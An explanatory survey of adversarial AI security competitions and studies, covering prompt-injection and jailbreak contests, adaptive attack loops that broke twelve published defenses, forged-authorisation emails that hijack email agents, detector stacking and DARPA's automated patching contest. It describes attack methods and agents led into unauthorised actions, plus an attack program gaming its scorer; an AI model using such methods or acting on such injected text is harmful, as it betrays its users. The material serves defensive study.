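# What adversarial competitions reveal about how fast attack and defense co-evolve

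## How the contests work and how the balance is measured

Adversarial competitions are contests in which some people or programs try to break a system while others defend it, under rules that set what each side may do and what counts as a win. Computer security has run them as hacking contests for more than twenty years. Machine-learning researchers were holding them for image classifiers by 2017, and AI developers now pay members of the public to attack their models. Programs that learn a game by playing against one another are in a contest of the same kind. Each contest produces a record of scores, which can help show which side gains, and how quickly, when attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

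The attackers are called the red team and the defenders the blue team. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a red team that imitates a real adversary with the owner's permission, a blue team that guards the system, and a neutral white team that referees.

### Who moves when

In puzzle-style capture-the-flag, teams attack but don't defend. The organisers build programs with deliberate security holes and hide a string of characters, the flag, inside each one. A team can read the flag only after breaking in, so submitting it proves the team broke in. Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026) describe the usual event in *To Play or Not to Play*, which looks back on twenty years of running a university team in Berlin. Every team gets the same challenges, in categories such as cryptography and web security, and has 24 to 48 hours to solve as many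 as it can.

In an attack/defense contest, each team receives an identical copy of a machine running about eight vulnerable services. Teams must patch their own copies without breaking the services while exploiting the same holes in everyone else's. The organisers plant new flags to steal every round. A round is one move by each side, after which either may change its methods. The scoring has to reward both attack and defense. In the version for AI agents in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a team earns 100 points for an ordinary flag and 13 points per round for each service that passes its checks, and loses 5 for a broken one, so one stolen flag is worth nearly eight rounds of keeping a service working.

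In a two-phase contest, defenders submit their work, the organisers freeze it, and then the attackers start. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe one in which teams wrote defenses to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret. Of 72 submissions, 44 passed a check that the chatbot was still useful, which was needed because a chatbot can keep a secret by refusing every request. The attackers then held 137,063 chats with these 44 defenses and broke each of them at least once.

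In one-sided red-teaming, participants attack fixed models and nobody competes as a defender. The largest recurring example is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan runs with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an edition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further editions in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, so developers can respond between contests, though not during them.

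Finally, leagues are growing populations of players, including old versions, that train against one another. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), language models write small programs that fight inside a simulated computer, and each round's new program has to beat the champions of earlier rounds.

Attack/defense was the dominant format for hacking contests twenty years ago, but Schneider and colleagues find that puzzle-style events, which are cheaper to host, have since overtaken it. Much of the evidence from hacking contests therefore comes from events without a live defender.

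### What the attacker knows and may try

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. With full access, the attacker has a copy of the model and can compute which pixels to change to fool it. With queries only, the attacker sends inputs and sees the outputs, as any chatbot user can. With no queries, the attacker builds the attack against a different model and hopes it also works on the target.

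The attackers' level of access strongly affects which attacks and defenses look strong. In Kurakin and colleagues' 2017 contest, attackers could not query the models they attacked. The winning defense cleaned each image before classifying it. They reported that this kind of defense works against such attackers but fails against those with full access. The next year's contest gave attackers 1,000 queries per image. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2020), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues chose this middle setting because they thought full access was unrealistic and generic, no-query attacks were much easier to resist than attacks aimed at a particular model. Contests over AI agents can give attackers other advantages. Participants in the Gray Swan arena saw the whole conversation leading up to their attack and the exact action they had to cause, which a real attacker would seldom know.

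Attacks also differ in whether they change to suit the defense. A static attack set is a fixed list of known attacks, such as last year's hundred best prompts, replayed unchanged against every defense. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) notes that attacks built from fixed templates are easy to filter. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a specific defense. In the SaTML contest, for example, attackers noticed that some "secrets" came back identical every time, guessed that they were decoys, and steered the chatbot past them. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defense that turns incoming text into an image before the model reads it, and scores text attacks replayed unchanged as images separately from attacks tuned on the images directly.

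Kurakin and colleagues point out that a researcher who tests a defense against attacks prepared beforehand learns nothing about how it would perform against an attack nobody foresaw. This is the main argument for holding contests. Independent teams with a reason to win imitate real adversaries better, though their results are still weaker evidence than a proof.

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections are two very common kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give an answer its developer meant it to refuse, for example by presenting a request for forbidden instructions as a scene in a novel. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, to make the agent act against its user. In one scenario from the Gray Swan arena, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing email contains instructions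 to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

### Three measures

Organisers most often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal. This rate depends on which attempts are counted. In the Gray Swan arena, participants made 271,588 attempts, sent 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The definition of success also varies. In the human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the hijacked agent also had to finish the user's own task, a requirement that did not apply to the automated attacks in the same paper.

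The measured success rate also depends on the attacker, not just the model. Human entrants in the arena succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.0% of attempts. On scenarios from the same arena, the automated attacker in *Agent Against Agent* (2026) succeeded against that model on its first try 28.6% of the time. The automated attacker uses strategies it has already learned, so some of its effort probably came before the first counted try.

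The second measure is the effort needed for the first success, in attempts, hours or money. The average success rate is a poor guide to that effort for any particular target. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the first success would take 1/p attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. A rate of 0.5% would then mean about 200 attempts, which is not many for a determined attacker. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the arena, succeeded in 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios. If those attempts had been spread evenly and every scenario had been equally hard, participants would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 35%, so either the successes or the attempts were concentrated in some of the scenarios.

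Attacks can also have a low success rate per attempt but a high one over repeated attempts. In the SaTML contest, only 4% of chats extracted a secret, but in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of a team with a defense it attacked (51%), the team eventually extracted the secret. The 51% is a team success rate, the share of teams attempting a target that eventually broke it, however many tries they needed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) in its 2025 public contest. On a subset of the attacks collected there, ten queries were enough to bring the success rate close to 100% against most models.

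Fewer sources report the hours and money spent on attacks. *Render Before Reading* reports both. Seven hired experts spent 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, and 386 of their 2,894 attack strategies worked against at least one model. That is an average of about $52 per working strategy, though the first success may have cost far less.

The third measure is reply time, the time between one side's new move and the other side's effective answer. A contest can show it only if both sides get to move. Neither a two-phase contest nor a single edition of one-sided red-teaming can show how long a defender would need to patch a hole.

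A change in one of these measures may not show up in the others. Suppose attackers switch from working by hand, at $10 an attempt and a 5% success rate, to a program that costs 10 cents an attempt and succeeds 1% of the time. The defense looks better because the success rate has fallen, but the expected cost of the first success has dropped from $200 to $10. Or suppose a developer learns to close holes in two days instead of two months. Users are much safer, but the attack success rate against each new release on its first day might not change.

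### Reading a cross-play table

Even a carefully measured success rate is hard to interpret when both sides keep changing. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated predator and prey robots. They explain that a flat score between contemporaries can mean that both sides have stalled or that both are improving at the same pace. A rising score can mean that one side got better or that the other got worse.

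The remedy is a cross-play table, which scores the attacker from each round against the defenders from all rounds. The made-up example below covers three rounds, and each cell shows the attack success rate.

| | Defender D1 | Defender D2 | Defender D3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker A1 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Attacker A2 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Attacker A3 | 95% | 80% | 50% |

Both sides got much better, but the same-round scores on the diagonal don't show it because they stay at 50%. Down the first column, attackers go from beating D1 half the time to beating it almost always. Along the top row, A1's score falls from 50% to 5% as the defenses improve. Neither side has any reason to go back to an older version.

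If one cell changes so that A3 succeeds against D1 only 20% of the time, the diagonal is still 50, 50, 50. But D1, the oldest defense, works again and stops A3 more often than the newest defense does, so a sensible defender facing A3 goes back to it. The best attacker against D1 is now A2, the best defense against A2 is D3, and the best attacker against D3 is A3, which brings back D1. The two sides can repeat this loop forever, each winning its latest exchange without either making lasting progress. This is called cycling, and same-round scores alone cannot distinguish it from progress. Simione and Nolfi describe the same four-step loop and call it the most common outcome of earlier experiments in competitive evolution.

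Real tables are rarer than they should be. After the 2018 image contest, Brendel and colleagues made a small one by running both the winning defenses and older baseline models against the early attacks and the winning attacks. They found gains on both sides. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), Pahwa, Ge and colleagues made a fuller one, training one population of language models to hide weaknesses in code changes and another to catch them. Attackers evaded defenders from the same round about 14% of the time, with no trend over 1,000 training steps. Early attackers got past late defenders only about 5% of the time, while late attackers got past early defenders about 38% of the time. This mostly matches the first table. Some attackers also did unusually well or badly against particular defenders, by more than sampling noise would explain, so the pattern of the second table may be present to a small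 degree.

The whole table matters for choosing winners as well as for measuring progress. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) proposes scoring each player on its entire row or column, so that none can win by fitting a single rival. The way the cells are combined also matters, because a defense with the best average can still have a very poor worst-case score, its result against the attack that hurts it most. A table contains only the opponents that its own contest produced. *Digital Red Queen* therefore also tests its programs against 317 human-written ones that they never faced in training.

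People who study these scores draw four different conclusions. Some think attackers keep the advantage because they can study a finished defense and tune an attack to it. Others think defenders gain ground each round because each successful attack shows them what to fix. A third group thinks neither side leads for long because the other responds to every advance. A fourth thinks the rules decide who wins, so a change in access, time limits or scoring could change which side wins the same contest.

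## The case that attack keeps the edge

People who think attackers keep the advantage usually point to who moves first. A defender has to choose and deploy a design, and the attacker can then study it, find its weak point and build an attack to fit. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, named their October 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second* after this sequence.

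An attacker also needs to find only one attack that works, while a defense has to hold against many possible attacks. One of the winning defense teams in the 2024 SaTML contest, whose defense was broken like all the others, drew this lesson in the report by Debenedetti and colleagues. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a growing imbalance in which the attacker learns a little more about the defense's limits from each failed attempt, while a fixed defense gains no information about the attacker.

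### What moving last is worth

Moving last can help even when neither side is more skilled. In the version of the previous section's made-up cross-play table where attacker A3 succeeds against defender D1 only 20% of the time, a defender who has to commit first should choose D3. The attacker's best answer to D3 is A3, which succeeds 50% of the time, while the best answers to D1 and D2 succeed 80% of the time. If the attacker has to commit first instead, the same set of defenders can hold any of the three attacks to 20% or less.

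This is an instance of a general inequality. Write s(a, d) for the success rate of attack a against defense d. Then

max over a of [min over d of s(a, d)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of s(a, d)].

The left side is the best an attacker can guarantee when committing first, and the right side is what the attacker gets when replying to a defense already in place. Moving second therefore never hurts the attacker, but it doesn't always help. In the original version of the table, A3 is the best attack against every defense, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting, and both sides equal 50%.

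The size of the advantage therefore has to be measured by comparing the success of attacks tuned to a particular defense with that of attacks chosen without seeing it.

### One loop against twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues looked at 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues thought these figures meant little, because the tests typically used either static attack sets or off-the-shelf attack programs that had small budgets and weren't adapted to the defense. Defenses for image classifiers had repeatedly fallen to variants of known attacks after similar tests.

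An existing kind of attack was enough. All of their attacks repeat four steps: propose some candidate attacks, score how close each one came to working, select the most promising, and update the method that produces the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways.

The gradient version uses the target model's internals to calculate which changes of wording would make the forbidden output more likely. Nasr and colleagues found this unreliable for text and used it on only one defense. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is itself a language model. It plays 32 sessions per target, with five tries in each, and receives the target's response and a score after every try. Training then reinforces whatever scored well. The search version keeps a pool of candidates. One language model rewrites the better ones and another rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. A record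 of only successes and failures wouldn't show which failed attempts came closest, so without the ratings the search would be close to random until its first success.

In the fourth version, people run the loop by hand. More than 500 took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep refining an attack that already worked.

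The automated attacks gave these results:

| Kind of defense | How it is meant to work | Defenses | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Extra instructions keep the model on the user's task or away from harmful answers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more for all three |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
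| Filtering | A separate detector screens the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden test reveals whether the text has hijacked the model | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The gap between old and new figures is often very large. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the attacks in a standard static set and 96% of the attacks that the search program tuned against it. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, since an attack program can learn to score well without breaking the defense. Their program did this at one point by repeating a phrase until the target echoed it.

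Attacks on MELON help separate the effect of the attacker's knowledge from that of persistence. This defense runs the model a second time with the user's request swapped for a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions anyway. Against one model, attackers using a search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing this design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Knowing the design clearly helped, but most of the attackers' success came from repeated attempts with feedback. The human contest also suggests this, because the organisers didn't tell participants whether a defense was in place.

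A crowd of people can also find holes that a single automated run misses. On 29 scenarios that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the humans together in 100%. The comparison is lopsided, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, because it sets one run of a program against up to several hundred people and counts a human success if anybody got through. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

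GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than the other models did. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no added defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

### What two public contests add

The SaTML contest used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so it is outdated as a measure of AI models, but it is still useful for understanding how the attackers won. Defenders knew exactly what they had to protect, a six-character string. They could write instructions for the model, a filter in ordinary code and a second filter run by a language model, each at most 512 characters long. Attackers could practise without limit on copies of each defense that held different secrets before making their scored attempts.

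The best attackers used this practice to learn how the filters worked. Some used a defense to check their guesses without using up a scored attempt, because it responded differently when a message contained the true secret. Only a small share of the chats succeeded, but together they broke every defense. Debenedetti and colleagues say filtering is hard partly because an attacker can keep trying until something gets past the filter, while the defender can't keep updating it.

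The 2025 agent red-teaming challenge was much bigger and used then-current models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 people spent a month attacking agents built on 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes. The 44 scenarios included a medical clerk with access to other patients' records and a sales agent bound by a legal price limit. Only 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but participants succeeded repeatedly against every model and against every rule that the organisers had asked them to break.

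Attacks through the chat window succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions on average, and indirect prompt injections in 27.1%. The difference was widest for forbidden actions, such as deleting a user's calendar, at 4.2% against 36.8%. (Counting by session rather than by attempt is probably why these averages don't match the overall 3.4%.) An agent that reads other people's emails and web pages is therefore exposed to attacks that an ordinary chatbot doesn't face.

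To measure how success grows with repeated attempts, the organisers picked 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. One query produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviors, depending on the model. With ten queries the figure was close to 100% for most models, and 100 queries closed much of the remaining gap. The attacks also worked on two models that hadn't been in the contest. These results apply to an attacker who already has a collection of attacks that have worked before, and one starting from nothing would need longer.

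Success rises more slowly with repeated attempts against a more robust model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker, but some targets seem to resist however often the attacker tries.

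### An argument that better models may not answer

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that part of the prompt injection problem would remain however good the model became. Most defenses try to separate instructions from data, so that the agent obeys its user and treats everything else as material to read. But suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no trick wording. The agent should act on the claim only if it is true, so a defense that ignores all such claims will wrongly ignore the true ones.

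Their short proof of this starts with two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has forged the same appearance. The agent must therefore act with the same probability p in both. Its chance of carrying out the attack is p, and its chance of wrongly blocking the legitimate request is 1 − p. These error rates add to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Training can change p, but it can't make both error rates small.

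The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't show that every deployment has one. If a trustworthy check, such as a cryptographic signature or a question to the user, lets the agent tell the two situations apart, the theorem no longer applies to that pair. The researchers' case for "always" also rests on their judgment that attackers can keep inventing new contexts, while each kind of check covers only some of them. They add that this doesn't make defenses futile. An agent that works entirely on its own will face a tradeoff between doing too much and doing too little.

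Their experiment shows how large the problem can be without checks. An email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was allowed to read and summarise mail but not to send any. Ordinary emails containing a false claim of authorisation got it to send a message in 0.67% of 150 scenarios. An attacker model that had the assistant's instructions and could revise its emails up to 15 times in each of three runs succeeded in 96.7% of them. The successful emails typically included false evidence that the user had already agreed. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

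Two details qualify the 96.7%. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases and later revisions added the rest, so much of the jump came from knowing what sort of claim to forge, which the researchers had advised the attacker model on. The assistant had also been told to send mail without asking the user whenever it judged sending appropriate, which removed the most obvious check. Clear limits from the user can sharply reduce unauthorised actions. In a separate test with no attacker, where one email mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one, GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Both rates fell to zero when the user had said that outside messages needed approval, though GPT-5.2's fell only from 65% to 12%.

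Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that as models get better at spotting familiar injections, attackers will turn to false context. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) already provides some evidence of this. It describes attacks that use false data instead of hidden instructions. They worked on commercial products, including the browser agent Claude in Chrome and the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A detector that looks for hidden instructions may miss such an attack.

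### How well the case holds up

In all of the contests and break-in studies above, the defenders could not respond to the attacks. The SaTML defenses stayed frozen during the attacks, and Nasr and colleagues tested the 12 published defenses as finished designs, with no later round for repairs. As the inequality shows, whoever moves last has the advantage of replying, and in these studies that was always the attacker. The studies can't show whether defenders with a chance to repair their defenses would have closed the holes, or how many new ones the attacker would then have found.

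Still, every defense spends the time between its release and its first repair in the state these studies tested, and a repair doesn't bring back a stolen password. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes this argument in a June post about a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts to hijack an AI agent had failed. He thinks training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

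Breaking a defense at least once is also an easy standard for attackers to meet, and it gets easier as more teams enter. In the SaTML contest, an average of 27 teams attacked each defense. If each team had a 10% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. So all 44 defenses could have been broken even if some of them stopped most attackers. Of the 65 teams that attacked, 30 never extracted a secret.

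Nasr and colleagues write that their "aim is not to study how hard it is" to break a defense, only whether it can be done. Their data still offer some hints about difficulty, and the 12 defenses seem to differ more in that respect than in whether they can be broken. In the human contest, MELON cut the success rate against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% of submissions to 0.4%. PromptGuard seemed to do nothing useful for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Each comparison rests on a single task, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but a defense that makes attackers work 20 or 30 times as hard is better than one that has no effect, even if both are eventually broken.

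Nasr and colleagues answer that security researchers have long assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Good ciphers are secure under that assumption because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. A defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard, and they don't want people to treat it as secure. They grant that filters are worth having against careless or opportunistic attackers.

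This answer is convincing when the attacker is determined. PIGuard was the most resistant filter tested, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it raised the median number of queries before a first success from 13 to 46, among searches that succeeded. Since a query usually costs very little, this is a small obstacle. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The answer is weaker for attacks on many low-value targets, where a modest rise in cost or in the risk of detection could make the attacks unprofitable.

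The count of 12 out of 12 also depends on which defenses were tested. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside material, such as a system called CaMeL. In most of their scenarios, attacks on such a design would have been bound to fail, because nothing in an email could change which actions the agent took. They point out that these designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian similarly object that an agent that can't act on what it reads can't act on a genuine approval either. Still, a defense can work despite these limits, and the list of tested defenses lacked the strongest candidates.

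Newer results are the hardest for the attackers' side to explain. In 2025, ten queries from the challenge's collection broke nearly everything. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's unofficial notes on Anthropic's published test results, covers a later version of that benchmark with 19 scenarios. Single attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time, and the success rate stayed near zero even with 100 attempts. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that a harder benchmark has since replaced that one because Claude models almost never failed it. On the replacement, according to Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against the best model from another company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based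 prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

Those who believe attackers keep the edge can answer that the 12 broken defenses also had low benchmark scores at first. TechFeed describes the new benchmark as 1,130 attack patterns chosen because they work widely, which makes it closer to a static attack set than to an attacker who studies Opus 5. Willison makes much the same point about the 6,000 failures. If those attempts were a fair sample of future attacks, 6,000 failures without a success would put the success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, with 95% confidence, but that limit wouldn't apply to a more skilled attacker who wasn't in the sample.

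This answer has force, but it can explain away any result, since one can always suppose that a better attacker would have got through. Nasr and colleagues accept something close to this. They hold that an evaluation can never prove a defense robust, and that evaluators can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. A series of well-funded, adaptive attempts that fail would therefore count against their side.

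Researchers who propose defenses have begun to run adaptive tests, but they allow the attacker few attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an attacker who knows how each defense works up to 10 rounds against it. *RATION* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, lets the attacker revise attacks after seeing how the agent and the defense responded. One of the adaptive attacks in *APEX* (2026), another defense for agents, gets up to five attempts per case. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries. Even against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense, at least half of their successful attacks took 13 queries or more, so a limit of five or ten would have missed at least half of them. Newer attack programs may need fewer tries, but a defense that survives five attempts has not been tested against the kind of attacker that broke the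 12 defenses in Nasr and colleagues' study.

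## The case that defense gains with each round

The studies that favour attackers mostly gave defenders a single turn. People who think defense gains ground look at what happens when defenders get another. After a contest, defenders have a record of every attack, including the failed ones, which they can use to block known attacks, retrain their detectors and fix flaws. Attackers then have to find something new. Some would add that ordinary software has a finite number of flaws, so each repair leaves fewer to find.

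Defenders can also stack safeguards so that an attack has to get past all of them at once. People who think defense is gaining expect a successful attack to take more attempts, hours or money with each round, until most attackers give up. Few of them expect the success rate to reach zero.

### An email contest with a second phase

Organisers of public contests rarely strengthen the defenses and then invite the attackers back. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft-led challenge that did this. Participants wrote emails to a simulated office worker whose AI assistant read the inbox. The worker made a routine request, such as asking for a summary of recent mail, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent a message the attacker chose to an outside address.

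An attack succeeds only if the assistant retrieves the email, the detectors let it through, and the assistant uses its sending tool with the right address and text. Participants knew how each defense worked and were not penalized for failed attempts. After each attempt, they learned which steps had succeeded but never saw the assistant's reply.

The first phase ran from December 9, 2024 to February 3, 2025. Its 40 challenges combined four inbox scenarios, two models (Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) and five defense setups. The 292 teams sent 370,724 emails, and about 3,000 (under 1%) succeeded at every step. Detectors flagged another 21,400 that would otherwise have succeeded, so they stopped nearly nine in ten of the attacks that could have worked.

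The emails that evaded the detectors were also less effective. About 4% of them got the assistant to use its sending tool, compared with 19% of the emails that a detector flagged. Some of the undetected emails were harmless tests of what would pass, but Abdelnabi and colleagues think there is a tradeoff between hiding an attack and making it work.

The defenses differed a lot. The team success rates below are for the scenario in which the attacker had to steal a figure from another email and GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. The numbers of tries are averages over all four scenarios.

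| Defense | How it works | Team success rate | Mean tries before first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | Judges whether the wording looks like an injection | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text and tells the assistant not to obey it | 52.9% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | Checks whether reading the email shifts the model's internal activity towards a new task | 44.0% | 159 |
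| LLM judge | Asks a language model whether the email is an attack | 31.8% | 506 |
| All of them stacked | An attack has to beat every defense at once | 16.6% | not reported |

The number of tries varied enormously between teams, so a few very persistent ones pull these averages up. But the averages leave out every team that gave up.

The organisers then spent less than six weeks rebuilding the defenses. They updated the text classifier, ran TaskTracker on newer models, revised the judge's instructions and told the assistant more firmly to separate the user's request from incoming mail. They removed special markers that top teams had used to make part of an email look like a new request from the user. They also added a blocklist of phase 1 attacks that catches paraphrases as well as exact copies. The second phase ran from March 13 to April 17, 2025, and brought in 110 more teams and 90,916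 emails. Nobody got past the full stack on GPT-4o-mini, but three teams beat it in one scenario on the weaker Phi-3, according to a leaderboard that appears to date from this phase.

Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that the two phases are not a controlled comparison, so the results don't clearly show a win for defense. They changed six things at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The second phase also kept only two of the four scenarios, one of which had been the hardest for people attacking GPT-4o-mini in the first phase. It lasted five weeks instead of eight, with a different mix of teams.

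After the contest, attacks from both phases were replayed through old and new detectors. The resulting small cross-play table shows the share of each phase's attacks that each detector caught, counting only emails that had got the assistant to use its sending tool.

| Detector | Phase 1 attacks | Phase 2 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
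| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker on the newer Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Updating the text classifier improved detection by 6 or 7 points, but the attackers' new methods lowered it by 18 or 19, so the updated classifier did worse against new attacks than the original had against old ones. The judge's miss rate also rose, from 0.6% to 3.5%. TaskTracker, however, caught more of the new attacks than of the old. One possible reason is that the second-phase assistant was harder to manipulate, and an email strong enough to work may also leave a clearer trace in the model's internal activity.

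The same replays show why stacking detectors helps. The original classifier missed 39.6% of phase 1 attacks, and TaskTracker on Phi-3 missed 23.9%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss about 9.5% (0.396 × 0.239), which is close to the 11.0% they actually missed. Two versions of TaskTracker would together have missed 2.8% if their misses were independent, but they missed 7.3% because similar detectors tend to fail on the same attacks. A stack of two TaskTrackers, the classifier and the judge missed 0.2%.

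That last figure overstates how well the stack works, because it comes from a static attack set and most phase 1 challenges had involved at most one detector. In the data-theft scenario, one team in six beat the whole stack. The stack also flagged 10% of 1,000 ordinary emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, a rate that Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too high for real use without further tuning.

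The collected attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest. Replayed attacks triggered an unauthorised use of the sending tool 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning, and 32% on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections. On earlier agent benchmarks, at most 0.2% of attacks had succeeded against GPT-5. With a changed setting or a reworded goal, the attacks also worked on GPT-4o in other tasks, with success rates from 28% for uploading files to 45% for deleting calendar entries.

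This weakens the idea that a developer can rely on a newer model to have fixed old vulnerabilities. But the success rates fall from one model to the next, and even newer models seem harder to attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques that had worked in phase 2. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the attacks that failed, so both numbers are probably well below what a persistent attacker could achieve.

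### Repairing software with nobody attacking

The biggest measured gain for defense comes from a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Organisers hid flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs, and each team built an AI system to find and repair them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 37% of the planted flaws in the August 2024 semifinal and 86% in the final a year later. The share they patched rose from 25% to 68%. In the final they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

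Reported percentages differ because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the number to 63. The teams found 54 flaws and patched 43, which would be 77% and 61% of 70. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of the corrected total. DARPA's text also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams had identified, but that share is 80% (43 of 54).

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the finalists' code and the organisers' records and attributed much of the outcome to reliability. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. The winner scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, but most of that lead built up after the second- and third-placed systems had stopped working partway through the 143-hour final. Another system produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. The third-placed team would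 have come second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions.

They also tested how hard the flaws were to find and patch. An off-the-shelf fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash, found 34 of the 63 under ideal conditions. Two simple AI agents, given proof of each flaw, correctly patched 31 and 33. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only these basic methods would have finished in the top three. But the finalists found and patched many flaws that the basic methods couldn't, especially in Java programs, where the fuzzer found only 4 of 23.

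The rise from 37% to 86% reflects other changes as well as better technology. Only the best seven of 42 teams reached the final, and they had three unscored practice rounds first. The organisers also loosened the limits on computing and dropped the semifinal rule that a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found and proved itself. I would still be surprised if these changes explained most of a rise this large, but nobody ran the 2024 systems on the 2025 flaws to check.

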